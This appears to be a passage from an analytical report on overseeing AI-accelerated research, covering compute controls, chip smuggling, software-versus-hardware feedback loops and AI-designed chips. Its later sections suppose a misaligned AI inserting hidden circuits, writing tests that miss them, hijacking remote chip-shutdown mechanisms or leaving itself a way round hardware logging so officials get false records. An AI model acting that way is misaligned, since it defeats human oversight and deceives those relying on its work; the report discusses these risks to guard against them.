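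Some of these figures would help settle questions that researchers now answer with guesses. With records of how researchers spend their time, others could test Kwa's estimate of how much AI speeds them up. Figures on how companies divide their computing power would replace the single press report that Whitfill and Wu had to rely on when they studied whether a shortage of chips would hold back research.

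Companies could report spending, staff numbers and computing use fairly easily, since they already have most of the data. Tracking faults in AI's work would take the most effort, because somebody would have to go back through old code and experiments and record how closely people reviewed each one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect the more sensitive figures, such as those on attempts at subversion and AI's role in major decisions, and perhaps publish only industry totals.

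### Anthropic's own threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold Anthropic has set itself for AI-accelerated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would previously have taken two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

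On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the abilities it expected future models to have, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has already seen.

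Acting on a forecast makes sense here because measurements come late. By the time a new model's test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. In a version of the filing from 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Anthropic can read all its own code and data, so if it missed a speed-up, officials who get a summary every three months will probably miss one too.

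The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts during its assessment but couldn't publish them. Zinner also found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of the decision from a document for investors, which a company has to file only if it is selling shares to the public.

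Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic mainly to closer monitoring. Its policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more security research, more tests for misalignment and further risk reports with outside review. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

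### Using data centres to restrain software

Because software needs chips, a government could try to slow software progress by limiting data centres. This may be easier now than later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that relatively few large sites hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

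A ban on new data centres might not slow software progress much, because companies could keep improving their software on the chips they have. Its effect would depend on how soon they ran short of computing power for experiments, which researchers haven't settled. Control over installed chips would be more dependable, because a data centre that is switched off can't run experiments or the AI systems that do research.

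Switching everything off would also stop all the useful work, so a government would want to stop only certain jobs. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular AI research workloads. To pause them, officials need to know what the chips are doing, and they can't learn this from the building or its power use. The 10^26 training run in the example would occupy about 2% of Colossus 2 for three months, or all of it for about two days if the chips could work together efficiently.

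AI research is harder to identify than a big training run. An agent that improves a training method runs on the same kind of chip and produces the same kind of output as one that fixes a payroll program. To tell them apart, officials would need records from the data centre's operator or the AI company. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that log their own work, or that stop when a digital licence expires, but both ideas need more research.

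Restricting AI gets much harder once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Deleting a dangerous model might not reassure anyone, because its owner couldn't prove that no copies remained.

Barnett also argues that limits on training compute would work for only a few months without limits on research, since new algorithms would keep reducing the compute needed. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to make major advances, but interviews would achieve much less if AI systems did the research. Barnett works at MIRI and writes for governments that may want to halt AI development. A government that only wants to know what is happening could use weaker measures.

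### Chips that escape the controls

Chip controls can also miss some chips. Barnett is particularly worried about smuggling, because smuggled chips may be missing from the sales and financial records that officials would use to trace them. A state that expected a ban on advanced AI could also secretly stockpile chips beforehand, and one with chips in secret military data centres might refuse to let inspectors in. Diplomatic or economic pressure might deal with a few uncooperative countries, but enough untracked chips for one large training run could undermine the whole scheme.

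Even with leaks like these, chips are easier to control than code. Smugglers have to move each chip, and each one adds a fixed amount of computing power for one buyer. A leaked algorithm costs almost nothing to copy and can improve every suitable chip its new owners have. Barnett rates hidden chips as difficult to bring back under control and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

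Better software also makes smuggled chips more useful over time. A buyer with 320 smuggled H100s, or forty servers, has about a hundredth of the compute needed today for the 10^26 run in the example. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, the same chips will be enough for that run in two years.

### The costs of closer oversight

Monitoring what people do with computers can expose private information and trade secrets. If officials collected details of every leading company's training methods in one place, spies and thieves would have a strong reason to steal them. A leak would spread the improvements the government wanted to control. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment.

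Powers over computing can also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one. Sastry and colleagues point out that attackers, or a misaligned AI system, might take over a mechanism for switching off chips remotely. Slowing AI research could also delay medical treatments.

These burdens vary widely with the kind of oversight. Confidential reports on spending, incidents and the use of computing power would burden companies little and reveal few technical secrets. Independent testing before internal use would be a greater burden, because it could delay research and give outsiders access to unreleased models. Remote control over chips carries the greatest risks, and Sastry and colleagues would consider it only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

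Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, which protects most people's privacy. Governments can easily do this while a dangerous training run needs 32,000 chips, because only large organisations have that many. If the number fell to 320, a government that wanted to catch every such run would also have to monitor many universities and ordinary businesses.

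## When would AI-designed hardware matter more?

AI-designed hardware would matter more if software progress stalled early and further gains had to come from better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, put the chance that AI-driven software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating at about 50%. Adding AI's work on chip technology raises the chance to 75%, and adding robots that build and run chip factories raises it to 90%. These figures imply a 25% chance that acceleration needs better chip technology but not the robots, a 15% chance that it also needs the robots, and a 10% chance that progress doesn't keep accelerating even with all three. The estimates are conditional on AI having taken over the relevant work and on no government or conflict interfering.

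Hardware could also matter more for reasons unrelated to acceleration. Cheap chip design could give more people access to advanced chips, and a fault in a chip can weaken every program that runs on it.

### If software progress stalls

The estimates rest on r, the returns to research effort, which has to be above 1 for a loop to accelerate.

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance of accelerating on its own | Room for improvement |
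|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2 | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | About 4, before a last deduction | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 10^5 times, using energy available on Earth |

The software estimate draws on efficiency gains in several kinds of program. The r values are about 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. Adjusting for gains in ability and for limited computing power gives an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Because the range extends well to either side of 1, a 50% probability that r exceeds 1 is reasonable.

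The record for hardware is much stronger. Each doubling of the industry's total research input yielded roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. This is consistent with the eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cites. To keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 despite that fall, the industry must have increased its research effort about eighteen-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Computing power doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, or about five times for each doubling of effort.

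Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill then adjust the figure of five.

1. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers r to about 3.
2. Better chips let developers train more capable AI as well as run more of it, which might raise r to about 6.
3. The easiest improvements are already gone, which lowers r to perhaps 4.
4. Some experts think today's kind of chip is near its limits, so r should be lower still, though probably well above 1.

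The second step is the most generous. Without it, and with the same proportional cut in the third step, r would be about 2, which still leaves some margin. A bigger worry is that the historical gains came largely from shrinking transistors, which the industry can't do indefinitely. That may be why the three researchers put the chance of acceleration at only 65% despite their high estimate of r. They didn't use a formula to get their percentages, and they call their work a "rough research note".

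The argument for chip production is simpler, but it isn't supported by a comparable historical record. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though new methods have usually more than made up for scarcity.

The loops are also likely to succeed or fail together. If extra intelligence turns out to help little with research, for example because physical experiments limit how fast research can go, all the loops will be weak. If software and chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain acceleration would be 82.5%, rather than the estimated 75%.

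### How much room each loop has

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) compares AI with the human brain to estimate how much more efficient AI software could become. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. If the first AI as able as the best people takes 10^29 operations to train, software could become 100,000 times as efficient by matching the brain. It could also surpass the brain, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought estimates that this could add another factor of 10^4 to 10^10, which puts the middle of the range for the total gain at 10^12.

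The estimate for chips is based on Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. Under this limit, one joule is enough for at most 3 × 10^20 erasures. At roughly ten erasures per operation, a perfect chip would do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement.

Most of that improvement would require a kind of chip that nobody makes yet. Forethought estimates that current technology could yield a gain of about 200-fold. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* gives a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

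Energy limits how far chip production can grow. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy.

So physical limits give little reason to expect software to stall before hardware. Software would be more likely to stall because good ideas became too hard to find, or because researchers ran short of computing power for experiments.

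Trammell (2026) gives another reason in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company could have more AI researchers than it can usefully put to work at once, a limit that standard models leave out. Better ways of dividing and combining their work would raise that limit, but if those improved too slowly, full automation would speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

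This objection favours hardware in one respect, because shortening a single long experiment takes something like faster-running chips, while having more chips lets a company run more experiments side by side. Trammell suggests giving groups of AI agents of increasing size the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how much more the larger groups achieve. If the gains levelled off at a few thousand agents, a software stall would look much more likely.

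### A short surge, then slow growth

Software progress might be very fast before it stalls. In what Forethought calls the "bumpy" scenario, software efficiency quickly rises about a thousandfold, then improves more slowly. Chip technology or chip production then drives growth, which is slow at first because making chips and building factories takes time, but eventually becomes extremely fast. Forethought also describes a gradual scenario with no software surge, in which hardware-driven growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024.

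Forethought equates a thousandfold gain with roughly one jump in ability as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This jump would start from AI that could already do all of AI research, so the surge could produce a dangerous system before it ended. Hardware would then matter more only for what came afterwards. The gradual scenario supports the hardware-first view better because it has no such surge.

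Even then, it might take a while for hardware to matter more than software. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States imagines an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The industry expects its capacity for the most advanced chips to grow 14% a year. The engineer thinks this AI would raise that rate to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years, which would shorten the doubling time from about 5.3 years to between 4.1 and 4.5 years.

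Chip production is slow to expand, mostly for physical reasons. A leading factory takes two to four years to build, and its concrete alone needs about a month to reach full strength. One of ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. A new production process then needs one to two years of trial runs, because a change at one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later and no simulation predicts them all. Humanoid robots would help little, since the machines that make wafers already run automatically except for maintenance and repair.

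The engineer knows factories well but calls the 20% to 30% increase a guess. The estimate also covers only the number of chips made over the next few years, so AI could still improve what each chip does. *The industrial explosion* considers a later stage, with abundant AI labour and robots that can build more robots, and tentatively estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year. The two estimates are compatible if such robots are still some way off.

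The clearest sign of a software stall would be yearly efficiency gains falling well below today's roughly threefold rate even as AI did more of the research. So far the evidence is against a stall, because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster.

### If better software and better chips speed each other up

Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together. Suppose r is 0.7 for both software and chip technology. Each time research labour doubles, software and chip performance each double 0.7 times. Both gains let a company run more AI researchers, so labour doubles 1.4 times in all, and the next round goes faster. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add the loops' r values in this way.

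Tom Davidson later worked with three economists, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, to put this idea into a model of the whole economy. Their model adds an economic loop to the one between fields of research, in which extra output pays for more computing and more research. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

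Whether AI-designed hardware would matter more depends on how much of the economy's income goes to workers, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, and what share of tasks AI performs. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, while automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

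Their result for chips is the best evidence for the hardware-first view. The difficulty of finding new ideas has grown much more slowly in hardware than in other fields, so automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. A company that put all its AI researchers on software might neglect the field where they would do the most for long-run growth.

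The 13% threshold assumes, among other things, that tasks only people can do never hold everything else back. If they did, each additional AI worker would add less than the last, and the acceleration would fade. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues read this as showing what could happen "in principle".

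When the loops are only just strong enough to cross the threshold, the model can still take many decades to reach its most extreme growth. The simulation that reaches runaway growth within six years leaves out the bottlenecks and relies on AI doing all software research.

AI and the chips it runs on will very likely reinforce each other to some extent, because this has already begun. OpenAI's models helped to design Jalapeño, a chip that will run OpenAI's models. But AI probably saved only a month or two of a project lasting more than two years, so the link is still weak. It would show that this loop had become important if a chip company designed several generations in quick succession, with AI doing most of the work on each and each measurably better after manufacture.

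### If more firms and countries can design chips

Designing an advanced chip used to take a large team of specialists, but AI is reducing the number of people needed. In August 2026, the startup Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. Redwood was running on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that engineers use to try out designs. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes an agent that took 80 hours to design a chip for running AI models.

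Investors are betting that the cost will keep falling. *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (Dina, 2026) describes the startup's plan to let any company have its own chip and to compete with Broadcom and Marvell, which help large customers turn designs into silicon. If the plan succeeds, many more firms could have chips suited to their own AI models instead of buying general-purpose ones from Nvidia.

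Governments may find it harder to limit who can design advanced chips. The United States restricts exports to China of electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the programs engineers use to design chips. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* examines how Chinese firms are replacing these tools or working around the restrictions. American companies still dominate the market but are slowly losing share, and the controls threaten their revenue because China accounts for a significant part of their sales.

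AI agents don't remove the need for such tools, because so far the agents mostly operate them. The agent in Wang, Mao and colleagues' *ChipOmni* (2026) turned a plain-language specification into a finished layout without human help, but it relied on feedback from external engineering tools throughout. A country with good agents but no modern EDA tools would still need replacements for them. It could ask AI to write these, but they would be AI-designed software, so the spread of chip design may depend on software progress.

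New designers would still have to compete for the same limited supply of wafers, packaging and memory. Better design would help most where the factories are a generation or two behind, because the owner can improve the design much sooner than they can upgrade the factory.

Buyers of specialised chips will probably have more designers to choose from within a few years. A large change in who can train the most powerful AI seems much less likely over that period, because training would take tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. If first-time designers won large production orders for competitive AI chips, that would be good evidence of such a change.

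More designers would also have mixed effects on safety. Forethought expects a software-driven explosion to concentrate power in one country or even one company, while growth that depends on chip technology would give some influence to everyone in the supply chain. Growth that also depends on mining, construction and energy could favour China and the Gulf states. Wider access would make it harder for one company to dominate, but officials would have more developers to monitor.

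### If the fault is in the silicon

Meltdown, a processor flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018, shows how much damage a hardware fault can do. Modern processors save time by working ahead, and the affected ones ran some instructions before checking whether the program had permission to read the data. If it didn't, the processor threw away the result, but the discarded work left traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program could then recover the secret data by timing later memory reads.

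A malicious program could use this weakness to read memory belonging to the operating system, including other programs' passwords, even if those programs were perfectly written. Almost every Intel processor made since 1995 was potentially affected, so the weakness had existed for about 22 years before the researchers found it.

Fixing the flaw took much less time than finding it. Google's researchers told Intel about it in June 2017, and the makers of the main operating systems had changes ready around the time of the public disclosure. These changes hid most of the operating system's memory from running programs, which made some work slower. Intel later changed the circuits in new processors. So software can sometimes work around a flaw in a chip, though this can slow the computer down. When it can't, the owner has to replace the chip, stop using the faulty part or accept the risk.

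Meltdown is relevant to AI-designed circuits because the affected processors computed correct results while leaking data through timing. Engineers who checked only the results would have found nothing wrong. An AI system scored on making a circuit smaller or faster is rewarded for finding shortcuts like this, unless its tests also measure what information the circuit leaks.

Someone could also hide a function in a chip. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan had a processor manufactured with a tiny extra circuit that stored a little electric charge each time a program performed an unusual operation. After enough repetitions, the circuit gave that program full control of the machine. Ordinary tests would almost never trigger it. The researchers were worried about a dishonest factory employee, but an AI system that prepares the final layout would have a similar opportunity. No AI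 system is publicly known to have done this.

Engineers can check an AI's changes to an existing circuit quite well. A standard tool can prove that the old and new versions give the same output for every possible input, which rules out new logic errors and any hidden function that would change the output. The proof doesn't rule out leaks through timing or changes that someone later makes in the layout.

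A completely new design is harder to check because there is no old version to compare it with. The agent in Krishna, Krishna and Chin's *Design Conductor* (2026) designed a processor about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011, and tested it against Spike, a program that simulates how a RISC-V processor should behave. This comparison covers only the programs the agent runs. Wang and colleagues' design passed physical sign-off, the final checks on a layout before manufacture, but a design with a hidden circuit can pass those checks too.

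Another weakness is that the tests may not be independent of the design. Architect Labs says its AI system both designed and fully verified Redwood. If the same system writes the circuit and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both, and a system that wanted to hide something could write tests that miss it. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes another design, Frostbite, which has so far been through only pre-silicon tests. Its advantage in performance per watt over a simpler processor fell from 4.59 times to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned. Headline results can depend on what the AI system was able to prepare for, and safety test results may too.

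AI-designed chips will probably have serious accidental flaws eventually, as human-designed chips do. Deliberate sabotage looks much less likely for now, because people still direct these projects and check the results with other tools. That assessment would change if a manufactured chip had a leak or hidden function that came from the AI's part of the design.

Rapid growth in computing power limits the harm a flawed chip can do in AI data centres. Even if the chip supplied half of total computing power, its share would fall to an eighth 18 months later at today's rate of growth, provided newer chips didn't repeat the flaw. The Meltdown flaw lasted because each generation of processors inherited the same basic approach. Flaws could also persist in cars, factories and power stations, where chips stay in use much longer than in data centres.

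A hidden function would be especially harmful in chips that governments might one day use to monitor AI, such as those that log their own work or stop when a licence expires. A misaligned AI system that helped design the logging circuit could leave itself a way round it, and officials would then rely on false records of what the software was doing.

### How the ranking changes with time

The larger the software surge, the longer hardware would take to overtake software. The table uses the bumpy scenario's thousandfold gain, complete after one year, with no software progress after that. It compares this gain with two measures of hardware growth at today's rates. Total computing capacity grows about 2.6-fold a year, and computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year. The second rate is a rough guide to what better chips contribute without more spending.

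| Years from the start | Gain from software | Gain from total computing capacity | Gain from cheaper computing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 18 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 120 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 800 | 17 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 58 |

Total computing capacity catches up with the software surge after a little over seven years, but much of that growth comes from buying more chips, whoever designed them. Cheaper computing alone takes about 17 years to catch up, or eight and a half if AI doubles the pace of improvement. If the software surge were only tenfold, total capacity would catch up in about two and a half years and cheaper computing alone in about six.

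Over the next two years, AI-designed software is the larger concern under almost any of these assumptions, because most chips that AI starts designing now won't be in use by then. Over five to ten years, AI-designed hardware could become the larger concern if software progress stalls early and AI greatly speeds up chip research. If software progress doesn't stall, hardware may still become more important later, but largely because advanced AI has shortened the delays in making chips.

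Work on preventing hardware faults can't wait that long. A typical AI chip that engineers start designing in December 2026 would go to the factory in mid-2028 and enter data centres in mid-2029. Finding a fault is cheapest before mid-2028, while the design is still a file that engineers can edit.
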